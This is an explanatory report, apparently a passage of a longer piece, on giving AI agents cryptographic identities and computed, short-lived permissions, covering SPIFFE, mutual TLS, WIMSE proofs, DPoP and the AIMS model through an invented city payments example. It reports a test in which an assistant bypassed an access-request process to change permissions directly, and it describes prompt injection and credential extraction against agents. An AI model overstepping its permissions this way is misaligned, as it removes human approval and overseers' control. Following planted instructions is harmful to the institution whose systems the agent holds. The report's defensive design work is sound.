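# Deriving an AI agent's runtime authority from its cryptographic identity

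## Identity, authority and the AI agent

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until a task ends. Inside an institution, the tools are ordinary work systems such as the ledger, the mail server, the code repository and the personnel files. Each system gives access only to principals, which are people, organisations or programs that it can name and give permissions to. An agent therefore needs a name, proof that the name is its own, and permission for every step it takes. One way to supply that permission is to compute it while the agent runs, from the identity the agent proves with cryptographic keys and the institution's policy for that identity.

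Access control distinguishes identification, authentication and authorization. Identification is the claim to a name, such as a staff number or a program's identifier. Authentication checks that claim against evidence such as a password, fingerprint or key. Authorization determines whether the person or program may perform a particular action on a particular resource. A hospital porter with a genuine badge has been identified and authenticated, but is not authorized to open the pharmacy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the three operations as the foundation for managing agents. Much of the current discussion starts from this paper.

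### Keys, signatures and tokens

Cryptographic authentication uses a key pair, two mathematically linked values that a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The holder can use the private key to produce a digital signature on a message, a short string that depends on the key and on every character of the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different private key. Nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from the public key with today's computers.

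To authenticate a program, a service sends it a new random value. The program signs the value and returns it, and the service checks the signature. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse the signature, because the next value will be different. The program never sends the secret it signs with, whereas someone using a password has to send the password itself each time.

A public key contains no name, so an authority issues a certificate, a short document that pairs the key with a name and an expiry date. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key. A service that holds the authority's public key can then recognise thousands of programs it has never dealt with.

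Signed tokens use the same mechanism for other content. The usual format, the JSON Web Token, is a signed list of fields that state who issued the token, whom it concerns, which service should accept it, and when it expires. An access token lists what its holder may do, often as scopes, which are named permissions such as "read invoices". The signature prevents the holder from changing "read" to "write" without detection, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the whole token, and a bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. With proof of possession, the service also requires a fresh signature from the private key to which the issuer tied the token, so a copy of the token alone is useless.

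An identity provider is a service that verifies who a principal is. It keeps the register of staff and programs, checks the password or key when one of them signs in, and issues a signed statement that other systems accept instead of doing their own check. Those systems don't need to store passwords, and when an employee leaves, an administrator can close one account instead of a separate one in each system. An authorization server, which the identity provider often runs, issues access tokens after checking identity and policy.

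This report refers repeatedly to three standards. OAuth 2.0 defines how an authorization server issues and delivers access tokens. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a common way to report who has signed in. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, covers workload identity, which is the identity of a running program rather than a person.

### Why agents fit badly

These arrangements developed around people and fixed services. A person signs in, works for some hours and signs out, and she is accountable for what she does. A fixed service, such as a nightly job that copies invoices to an archive, makes the same calls each time it runs, so an administrator can read the code and list the permissions it needs.

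An agent's next step depends on a language model's output, and its operators often cannot list the steps beforehand. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege, the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task requires, when the required actions "might not be fully predictable". Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test by the writer's team of an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain more generally in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what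 an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Operators can also copy an agent, so it may be unclear what the agent's name refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four candidates. The name may refer to the model, meaning the trained weights, which are identical wherever they are installed, or to the agent proper, meaning the configuration of standing instructions, tools and credentials that turns a model into, for instance, a payables clerk. It may also refer to the workload, which is one running process on one machine, or to a delegated identity, which is the authority the agent draws from a person or organisation. A single configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. An institution that names only the model cannot tell two departments' agents apart, while one that names only the process can tell which container made a call but not on whose behalf.

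Time also complicates agent identity. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks to agents but concluded that they needed a separate one. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the initiative's discussion-group chair, John Fiske, points out that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely. Identities can remain after the agents that used them are gone. An agent's abilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls identity drift. Login sessions are designed for a person at the keyboard, but an agent that an employee starts on Friday may still be making calls when she is on leave, in another role or no longer employed.

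Asking the user to approve each step is a poor remedy even when she is present, because an agent that asks too often trains her to click "allow". In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments on the concept paper, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo compare this effect to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which criminals send a user repeated login prompts until he approves one to make them stop.

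The last difficulty has no close parallel among fixed services. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection is text planted in an agent's input, such as an email or a supplier's invoice, that the model treats as instructions. The agent's key, certificate and token all remain valid while the agent follows the planted text.

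Specialists disagree about whether existing identity systems can be extended to AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that they cannot, and that agents need an infrastructure designed from first principles. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that most of the problems are decades old (shared passwords, keys that never expire, access far wider than the job requires) and that current standards already provide the essential remedies. However, the standards review that Otsuka and colleagues present in *AI Identity* seems to support completing the existing systems more than replacing them. They rate SPIFFE and a related standard as ready for production use in authentication. They also find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well, where delegation means that a program acts for another principal while remaining identified as itself. They report gaps where authority passes through several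 agents in turn and where an agent's conduct departs from its declared purpose.

### Standing and computed permission

The quickest way to connect an agent to a system is to give it permission that lasts until someone withdraws it. An API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request, works this way. So does a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and which several agents often share. Fisher and Galluzzo list the consequences. A static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can make the same calls. It usually gives access to an entire service, not just parts of it. People leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. And when an agent uses an employee's own login, the records cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

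The alternative is to compute permission at the moment of use. The agent authenticates under its own identity and shows whom it is acting for. The authorization server looks up what policy allows for that combination of agent, person and task, then issues a short-lived token that grants only those permissions at one service. The agent's effective authority is the set of actions it can take at that moment, after every limit has been applied. Zero trust, an access model that grants no trust based on network location, applies the same idea by checking every request.

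Biometric Update illustrates the contrast with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a customer dashboard. If the assistant runs on a shared administrator account, it can grant the access immediately, but it can also grant anything else to anyone who persuades it. The log will show an administrator's action and contain no record of Emily or any approval. If the assistant's authority is instead computed at runtime, the workflow first checks that Emily works on that customer's account and may request view access. It then shows her what the assistant will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for view access. This authority lapses if unused, and Emily must confirm again for a different dashboard.

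The distinction between the two does not depend on the choice of technology. An institution can adopt OAuth and still issue tokens that last for months and carry every scope the service offers, and Fisher and Galluzzo say that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix over-broad access. Computed permission also requires someone to write the policy and keep it current, and the server that applies it must be available whenever an agent needs to act. A static key requires none of this, which largely explains the survey results.

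### How agents hold access today

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from surveys and studies that involved companies selling agent identity products. The most detailed is *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey of organisations by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, sponsored by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, 52% of organisations said it uses an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% its own dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity. The answers overlap because a company that gives one agent its own identity and runs ten others on a shared account counts under both headings. At most 36% of the organisations therefore give every agent a separate identity.

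The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) contains the survey's best-known figure, that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity. This figure should be read with care. In the report, 32% said they could do so "very clearly", and the 68% are all the rest, including any who chose a milder form of yes. In the same survey, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 18% reported using no agents at all but only 15% reported having none in production.

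Baron's question about how often agents' credentials change comes closest to measuring computed permission. Of the respondents, 20% said credentials are renewed continuously or at each use, which is roughly what computed permission requires. Another 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, 9% said rarely or never, and a third did not know. Nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need.

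Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity vendor Strata, found that 44% of respondents use or plan to use static API keys for agents and 43% usernames and passwords. Strata reports the same percentages as current use alone, and adds that 35% rely on shared service accounts. Otsuka and colleagues, citing another publication, report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The gap between 21.9% and Baron's 36% may be partly due to wording, since an organisation can open an account for an agent without writing any policy that treats it as an independent principal.

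Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* interviews Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, which is also a vendor. The company's research found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots have not been used since they were created, although their credentials still work. It also found that 51% of the actions such chatbots take on outside systems rely on hard-coded credentials, which are secrets written straight into the configuration, instead of OAuth. The figures presumably come from systems that the company had the chance to inspect, which may not be typical. Apelblat's explanation for the hard-coded credentials is still believable. He says that business users build many of these chatbots and know passwords and API keys but not OAuth, and that a hard-coded key is the fastest way to make a demonstration work.

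These sources define shared or static credentials differently and put the figure between 35% and 51%. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they have a stake in the answer. Still, none of their figures suggests that agents normally hold access through computed permission yet.

### The NIST project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes the designs. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues name existing standards that a demonstration might use, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but propose no new protocol. They also ask industry a long list of questions, with comments open from 5 February to 2 April.

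Some of the questions Booth and colleagues ask are basic, which shows how unsettled the field was. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and who issues, updates and revokes its keys. On authorization, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether policy can change when the agent gains a new tool. They also raise a subtler problem, which is that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer that is more sensitive than any one of them and that the user may have no right to see. Other questions concern tamper-proof logs, tracing an agent's act back to a human authorization, and limiting the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

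The paper limits the project to agents inside enterprises, where the institution has more control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. Possible use cases are office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. The initial effort excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and systems in which a language model only answers from its training data or from documents it retrieves. This scope makes the problem tractable, but it leaves out the shopping agent that arrives at a retailer's website with its owner's password. Fisher and Galluzzo describe that case as the greater challenge, because the retailer has little or no control over the agent's identity.

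The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a 10 November conference session on what NIST had learned from them. NIST (2026) followed the paper on 15 September with final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The same month, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in a software development setting, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary in FedScoop.

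*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is a blog post published on 27 October and written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should go into a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in both consumer and enterprise settings, a wider scope than the concept paper's.

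The NCCoE has not yet published the project's planned final product, a practice guide with working example systems and build details. In mid-November 2026, the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

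### Invoice 1187

An invented enterprise case illustrates each step of the process. A city employs a finance officer who may approve payments up to €10,000. The city also runs a payables agent, which may read invoices and prepare payments up to €5,000. The officer asks the agent to pay invoice 1187, for €4,200.

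## How an agent gets a cryptographic identity and proves it

The city's payables agent starts without a key or certificate. It runs in a container, a package of code and settings that a host machine runs apart from its other programs. An administrator could put a secret in the container beforehand, but anyone able to read the container's files could read it. Encrypting the secret wouldn't solve this, because the agent would need another secret to decrypt it. Workload identity systems avoid the problem by having the platform inspect the program from outside and issue a credential based on what it finds.

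SPIFFE standardises the names and credential formats, and its reference implementation, SPIRE, issues the credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe SPIFFE as the recommended standard for agents inside enterprises. A SPIRE installation has a central server, which holds a signing key and a register of programs, and a small component on every host. SPIRE's developers also call this component an agent, but it involves no language model, so "host component" is a clearer name.

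### Registration and the identifier

Before the payables agent first runs, an administrator adds an entry to the server's register. The entry contains the name the agent will receive, the hosts it may run on, and a list of selectors, the properties a process must have before SPIRE gives it that name. Here the selectors might be the finance department's section of the computing cluster, the account the container runs under, and the hash of the approved container image. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if even one character of the data changes.

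SPIRE's entry has no field for a human owner, so the city has to record separately who answers for the agent, why it exists and when someone should review it. Otherwise the city will end up with the leftover identities that Kantara described. Such a record is hard to maintain because there are so many identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises, which found 144 of them for every human one. Nobody can approve each process by hand at that ratio, so an entry describes a kind of process and SPIRE issues credentials to every process that matches it.

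The payables agent's identifier could look like this:

`spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent`

The prefix `spiffe://` indicates the format. The next part, `city.example`, is the trust domain, the set of systems that accept identities signed by the same authority. A service uses the trust domain to pick the public key for checking the credential. The rest is a path chosen by the city's administrators. SPIFFE attaches no meaning to the words in the path, though a person reading them may infer that the agent belongs to the finance department. The identifier grants no permission, and by itself it does not prove an agent's identity, since anyone can type it.

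Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* as draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft requires every agent to have exactly one identifier of this type, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists. An institution still has to decide what counts as one agent. If the city runs ten copies from a single register entry, all ten receive the same name, though each gets its own key. The city could add a copy number to the path to make its logs more precise, but its policies would then have to match a pattern of names.

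### Attestation and the first credential

Attestation means checking evidence about a program and its host before giving the program a credential. SPIRE attests the host first. When a machine joins the system, its host component must show the server which machine it is running on. A rented cloud machine can supply a document, signed by the cloud provider, that identifies the machine and the customer's account. The city's own hardware can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs with a key it does not release. Once the server has checked this evidence, it gives the host component a credential of its own and the register entries that apply to that host.

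The payables agent then connects to the host component through a local socket, a communication channel inside the machine, without presenting a password. The host component queries the operating system to identify the process at the other end, and looks up that process's user account, container image and place in the cluster. If the process has every property listed in the entry, the host component generates a new key pair and sends only the public key to the server, so the private key never crosses the network. The server signs a certificate that pairs the public key with the agent's identifier. Finally, the host component gives the agent the certificate, the private key and the authority's public keys, which the agent needs to check other programs.

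SPIFFE calls such a credential an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). The certificate is one of three formats. Another is a signed token that contains the workload's public key, so the holder has to prove possession of the private key. The third, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token, so copied credentials can still be a risk for an institution that adopts SPIFFE.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer the broader term "posture assessment" for the checks that precede a credential. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier one may need several independent signals. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular mechanism, and the signals they list range from hardware evidence to an operator's own assertion. Two cities could therefore both follow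 the guidance and have very different grounds for believing that a payables agent is genuine.

The private key also needs protection after SPIRE delivers it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest hardware-backed storage, such as a TPM or a secure enclave, where available. This makes the key harder to extract, though malicious code on the same host may still be able to use the hardware to sign data.

### Renewal and retirement

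SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the host component obtains a replacement, with a new key pair, about halfway through. Kasselman and colleagues treat every renewal as a chance to reassess the agent. If its host no longer meets the city's requirements, the city can let the credential expire without issuing another.

To retire the agent, an administrator deletes its register entry. SPIRE then stops issuing credentials under that name, but the last certificate remains valid for the rest of its hour. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, in which an authority publishes a notice that a credential is no longer valid. A delay of up to an hour is probably acceptable for an agent that summarises meeting minutes. If the agent prepares payments, the city should also remove its name from the ledger's access policy immediately.

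The city should avoid giving the old name to a different agent. The new agent would inherit any permission that an administrator forgot to delete, and an auditor reading the old logs could mistake one agent for the other. The city should also keep the owner's entry in its inventory after the agent is gone, since questions about a payment may arise years later.

### Mutual TLS

The agent can now contact the ledger. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do. With the current version, TLS 1.3, the exchange works as follows:

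1. The agent sends a random value and a temporary public key that it has generated for this connection.
2. The ledger replies with its own random value and temporary public key. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other's public key, which gives both of them the same secret without either having sent it. They derive encryption keys from this secret and encrypt the messages that follow.
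3. The ledger requests a certificate from the agent, sends its own, and signs a hash of the exchange so far.
4. The agent checks that a trusted authority signed the ledger's certificate, that the certificate is current, and that it names the ledger. It then checks the ledger's signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. The agent sends its certificate and signs a hash of the exchange up to that point.
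6. The ledger makes the same checks and takes the agent's identifier from the certificate.

Each signature covers the random values and temporary keys of one connection, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it on another. After the exchange, the ledger can attribute every request on that connection to the holder of the payables agent's key. When the agent requests invoice 1187, the ledger can identify the registered workload making the request. Policy determines whether that workload may read the invoice.

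This attribution depends on a direct connection between the agent and the ledger, which many institutions don't have. Requests may first go through a proxy, such as a load balancer that distributes them across several machines or a security gateway that inspects them. To read an encrypted request, the proxy has to be one end of the TLS connection. The agent therefore completes the exchange with the proxy, and the proxy opens a second connection to the ledger with its own certificate. The proxy can't reuse the agent's proof there, because the agent signed the values of the first connection, and it can't create a new proof without the agent's private key.

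The proxy can add the agent's name to the request it forwards, but the ledger then relies on the proxy to name the agent correctly. If the ledger also accepts requests from other sources, another program could put the same name in its own request. Kasselman and colleagues note similar difficulties on serverless platforms, where a cloud provider starts code on demand, and on edge networks that several customers share.

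### Signing each request

An agent can keep its proof intact across a proxy by signing the request as well as the connection. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing two ways to do this. Both use a Workload Identity Token, in which the trust domain's authority signs a statement pairing the agent's identifier with its public key. The agent sends this token with its request and uses the matching private key to produce a fresh proof.

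In the first method, the proof is a small signed token called the Workload Proof Token. It contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The agent can also include a hash of its access token, which stops a thief from using the proof with a different access token. The ledger checks the authority's signature on the identity token, takes the public key from that token and uses the key to check the proof. It then checks that the recipient and hashes match and that the proof has not expired.

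Kasselman and colleagues list no field for this token that covers the request body. Suppose the agent asks the ledger to prepare a payment of €4,200 and a compromised proxy changes the amount to €4,900. The proof would still be valid, and the new amount would be within the agent's €5,000 limit.

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard that WIMSE is adapting for workloads, let the ledger detect that change. The agent signs selected parts of the request, including the method (whether it wants to read or write), the path, the identity token and a hash of the body. The ledger reconstructs the signed text from the request it receives and checks the signature. It also has to hash the body again, because the signature covers only the hash. Developers have to choose carefully which parts the agent signs. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the standard's "request-target" component usually covers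 only the path and query, so the agent has to sign the method and the server's name separately to protect them.

Some proxies legitimately rewrite a request's address, which would invalidate a signature that covers it. The WIMSE draft therefore puts the intended recipient in the signature's own parameters, according to IETF notes from the group's July 2026 meeting. An attacker could also answer a request with a genuine, signed response to a different request. To prevent this, the server can now copy a one-time value from the request into its response signature. But response signatures are optional, and Jonathan Hoyland asked at the meeting whether an attacker could strip them. Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote the draft, replied that this depends on configuration. An agent that relies on signed responses therefore has to refuse unsigned ones.

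A third method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), is a finished standard for OAuth. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token. For each request, the agent signs a proof containing the HTTP method, the URL without its query, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. It attaches its public key, and the ledger checks that this key matches the hash in the access token. Since no authority has to certify the key, DPoP shows only that the caller is the party the server tied the token to, not which workload that party is, so the agent still has to authenticate to the authorization server by other means, such as its SPIFFE certificate.

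| Method | What the agent signs | What the ledger checks | What limits replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | A hash of the connection's opening messages | Certificate, expiry date, identifier and signature | New random values for each connection |
| WIMSE proof token | Recipient, expiry, unique number and token hashes | Identity token, proof signature, recipient, expiry and hashes | Short lifetime, named recipient and a record of used numbers |
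| HTTP Message Signatures, WIMSE version | Method, path, body hash, identity token and recipient | Identity token, signature, recipient and a new hash of the body | Expiry, named recipient and one-time values |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, unique number and access-token hash | Signature, and a match between the key and the access token | Short time window, a record of used numbers and an optional server-supplied value |

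A signature does not prevent someone from sending the same request twice. Mutual TLS ties the proof to a live connection, but a signed request can travel over any connection, so the ledger has to recognise repeats. It can record each request's unique number until the proof expires and reject any number it has already seen. If the ledger runs on several machines, they have to share this record. Otherwise, an attacker who captures a payment request could send it to a second machine before the proof expires and have the ledger prepare the payment twice.

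A service may want to see attestation evidence about the agent's host directly, but evidence attached to a TLS connection stops at the proxy, as mutual TLS does. In July, Tirumaleswar Reddy presented a draft that would put the evidence in each request's headers. One participant objected that evidence has to be tied to the session and cited a known vulnerability of this kind. Reddy answered that a unique value ties the evidence to the request. The working group had not adopted the proposal, which is one of several individual attestation drafts on the document list in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*.

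### The AIMS model

Kasselman and colleagues combine these parts in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It describes the functions an institution needs, which may come from one product or several. AIMS treats an AI agent as a workload that queries a language model. The agent needs an identifier and credentials for the same reasons as any other workload, and existing standards can supply them.

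The model is a stack in which each layer depends on those below it. At the bottom is the identifier, followed by the credential that ties it to a key, the provisioning process that issues and renews the credential, and authentication, in which the agent proves it has the key. Next come authorization, then monitoring and remediation, which let an institution reduce access when circumstances change. Two further parts apply to every layer: policy, which contains the institution's rules, and compliance, which checks that the system has followed them. In the city's case, a perfect rule about who may read invoices is of little use if SPIRE gives the payables agent's name to the wrong container.

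Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Such a key works for anyone who holds it and doesn't identify the holder. It also tends to be long-lived and is hard to replace because someone has to update every program that uses it. Where an older system can't accept a workload credential, they suggest that the agent exchange its main credential for one the system can use.

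The same approach can remove the key that an agent uses to call its language model. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes from an online meeting in June, links to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake on workload identity federation. A provider that offers this accepts a signed token from the customer's identity system and returns a short-lived credential. At the July meeting, the group's co-chair Justin Richer noted that three implementations differed, so a developer can't yet assume that code for one provider will work with another.

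The WIMSE working group has adopted the AIMS draft. On 9 September 2026, the IETF's record for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues listed it as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The working group now controls the text and can change it, but adoption is well short of approval. The July text, the last before adoption, gives the agent one identifier and places the user's identity in the access token. It has no dual-identity credentials. Earlier descriptions can mislead, such as the one from April in which Otsuka and colleagues treat AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections and say that it includes dual-identity credentials.

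Several of the specifications that AIMS relies on are unfinished too. In July, the credentials draft was in its final round of working-group comments, and the proof-token draft was meant to be finished before the next meeting, in San Francisco. Subject lines on the IETF's WIMSE mailing list (2026) show that the HTTP signatures draft had reached its final round of comments by late August. An institution that wants to build now can use SPIFFE certificates with mutual TLS and DPoP, which are all stable, and add the WIMSE proofs later.

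Pieter Kasselman argued in June that AI is software and that developers tend to invent new "AI" protocols for problems they have already solved. Some participants resisted the claim that agents are workloads. In July, one asked the group to separate the two concepts, and another opposed adopting the draft because he thought it conflated them. A third doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether a program with only a client number and a shared secret would qualify. Sheffer, who supported the work, said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it was unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

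The description fits the payables agent well because the city runs the container, controls the host and can attest both. It fits less well when an outside company hosts the agent and the city sees only an account on that company's service. An assistant on an employee's laptop is somewhere in between. The June notes suggest that the software that manages the institution's devices could supply the evidence for such an assistant, as a cluster does for a container. The objections therefore seem to concern where the model applies more than whether it works. Richer made much the same point when he asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload.

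### Keeping credentials away from the model

The AIMS draft contains one rule specific to agents. The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, or to credentials for the tools and services the agent uses. Otherwise, the model could reveal them in an answer, or an attacker could extract them through prompt injection.

The rule is practical because an agent consists of a model and ordinary code, and the model doesn't need to read or write a key. The model produces text, such as a request to call a tool named "read invoice" with the number 1187. The code interprets that text, adds the credential and sends the call to the ledger. When the ledger returns the invoice, the code passes it to the model without the credential.

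This separation fails easily if the model can run commands. A coding agent, for example, may be able to print configuration files or environment variables, where developers often keep secrets. SPIRE does not automatically protect its credentials from such commands. Its host component gives a credential to any process with the right properties, and a command that the agent starts at the model's request usually runs in the same container and under the same account as the agent. That command could therefore obtain the payables agent's certificate and private key. The city should run such commands in a separate container, under another account and without access to the SPIRE socket.

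For older systems that still need a password or API key, an agent can use a credential vault, a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them only to authenticated callers. Some vaults can also create a temporary database account for a single job. According to Otsuka and colleagues, version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts SPIFFE identities directly, so an agent can authenticate with the certificate it received at start-up and doesn't need another stored secret. But the agent's code then receives the password, and a careless developer can still write it to a log or include it in the model's input.

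A credential broker keeps the secret out of the agent, so a model that could read every file in the agent's container would not find it. If the city's supplier database accepts only an API key, the agent sends its request to the broker over mutual TLS, and the broker checks the agent's identifier and the requested operation. The broker then adds the key, forwards the request and returns only the answer.

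The broker also has drawbacks. It holds many secrets, which makes it an attractive target, and it has to be running whenever an agent needs to use an older system. The supplier database's log will show the same key for every call, so the city has to keep the broker's log to know which agent made each one. The broker prevents the model from disclosing a key, but it can't prevent a misled model from requesting something harmful that the policy permits.

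### What the credential identifies

The ledger now has good evidence that a process registered as the city's payables agent sent the request, but SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. The WIMSE charter, published in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, explicitly leaves static software identity and provenance to others.

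Attestation can cover some of the content. If the city builds the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) into the container image and uses the image's hash as a selector, changing the prompt changes the hash, and SPIRE does not issue the credential. Many developers instead load the prompt from a database so that they can edit it without rebuilding the image. The prompt can then change completely while the agent's certificate stays the same.

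An agent's tools are harder to attest because they often run outside its container, even when the container image lists their names and descriptions. A supplier can change what its "verify bank details" service does without changing the service's name, and an attestation of the agent's container would not detect the change.

If the city runs the model itself, it can hash the model's weights before loading them. If the agent calls a model on a provider's servers, the city has only the provider's statement about which model produced the answer. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, a document describing a model's training and intended use, has no cryptographic link to the model in operation. Even a correct hash would not identify the payables agent, because every copy of the model has the same hash.

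### Credentials tied to configuration

Some proposals put the agent's configuration into its credential. In Agentic JWT, which Abhishek Goswami proposed in 2025, the agent's identity includes a hash of its prompt, tools and settings. At runtime, a small library inside the agent's program computes the hash and requests a token, and the authorization server compares the hash with the registered value. Separate keys for each agent are meant to stop one agent from impersonating another within the same process. Goswami reports that a Python prototype blocked replay and impersonation attempts and added less than a millisecond of overhead. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but Goswami's own tests are weak evidence of how the design would withstand an independent attack.

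Such a hash is useful for detecting change. Suppose the finance department approves a prompt that tells the agent never to alter a supplier's bank details, and someone later deletes that sentence. An accurate measurement would produce a different hash, and the server could refuse to issue a token until a person had reviewed the edit. But correcting a spelling mistake also changes the hash, and a prompt that includes today's date has a different hash every day. Developers will probably hash only a fixed template, so the hash won't detect changes to the parts that vary.

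The hash proves less about the running agent. It isn't secret, so anyone who knows the approved prompt can compute it, and anyone who has seen it can repeat it. A signature shows which key holder reported the hash but not whether the report is true. An attacker who controls the process running the measuring library can report the approved hash while the agent uses a different prompt. A measurement from outside the process, by the host or dedicated hardware, is harder to falsify.

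Even an accurate hash covers only the text that someone measured. It does not establish that the prompt is good or that the model will obey it. The model also reads material that arrives after the measurement, so invoice 1187 could contain planted instructions without changing the hash of the agent's system prompt.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by also measuring the agent's behaviour. Their framework combines a fingerprint of the model and configuration, a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a record of the human owner and the delegated authority. The behavioural fingerprint includes response time and how often the agent refuses requests. In one of their examples, an agent documented as answering within 200 milliseconds is flagged because it takes 220. They aim to catch operators who register one model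 and secretly substitute another.

Ramil and colleagues present a formal argument that the check can detect such a swap without relying on the issuer who certified the model. Its practical value depends on choosing measurements that distinguish a swapped model from the usual model under heavy load. They acknowledge that a flag may result from a shortage of computing resources, and that coverage depends on how many properties the system measures and how tightly it sets the limits. A substitute model with the usual response speed and refusal rate would pass those two tests. Ramil and colleagues also say that their model hash removes reliance on third parties, but their list of attributes for that layer includes an issuer's signature, so someone still has to vouch that the hash belongs to the model in use.

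### Decentralized identifiers

The cryptographic part of that framework uses a decentralized identifier (DID), a name that its holder can create without asking a central registrar. The agent or its operator generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key. A service can use the identifier to look up a public document, often through a blockchain, that lists the agent's public keys and contact points. It can then use a key from that document to check the agent's signature.

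This establishes only control of a key. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so one operator could present a thousand apparently separate agents. A DID is more informative when paired with a verifiable credential, a signed statement about its holder. The city could sign a credential stating that a particular DID belongs to its payables agent and that the finance department is responsible for that agent. The agent would keep the credential and show it to whoever needed to check it.

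Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly, because operators copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar. Their argument fits an open market of trading agents better than a city hall, where all the systems already trust a common authority. SPIFFE gives the city short-lived certificates without a public registry, so a DID would add little when the payables agent reads invoice 1187 from the city's own ledger.

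A verifiable credential could be useful when the agent contacts a supplier that has no connection to the city's identity system. The supplier could check the city's signature on the credential without opening an account for the agent, provided it already had a reliable way to know the city's public key. Ramil and colleagues regard SPIFFE as complementary to their scheme. The city could use a SPIFFE certificate for internal calls and a verifiable credential for outside parties.

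## How an identity provider turns identity into limited permission

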